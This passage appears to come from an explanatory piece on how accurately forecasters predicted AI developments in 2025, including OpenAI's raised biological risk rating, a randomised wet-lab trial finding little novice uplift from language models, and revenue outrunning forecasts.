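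Forecasters have been wrong in both directions about biology. In the AI Digest survey, the median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that models could usefully help people with little training. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists to predict the result of a randomised trial with novices in a real laboratory, most overestimated how much language models would help (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

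*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial with 153 participants in which access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. The forecasters had also overestimated the novices who had only the internet, predicting that 12% would succeed when 7% did. So part of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is, rather than from misjudging AI.

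Forecasters can usually extend a trend in test scores, but few such trends have been charted for ordinary work. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the 2025 participants did worse at forecasting real-world effects. It also warns that research tasks in tests like RE-Bench are much tidier than real AI research, where the code may have millions of lines and useful feedback is slower.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, though revenue may be an exception. The participants predicted the FrontierMath score almost exactly, but the three companies' revenue was nearly twice their forecast. Customers may therefore have found the models more useful than even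 these optimistic forecasters expected.
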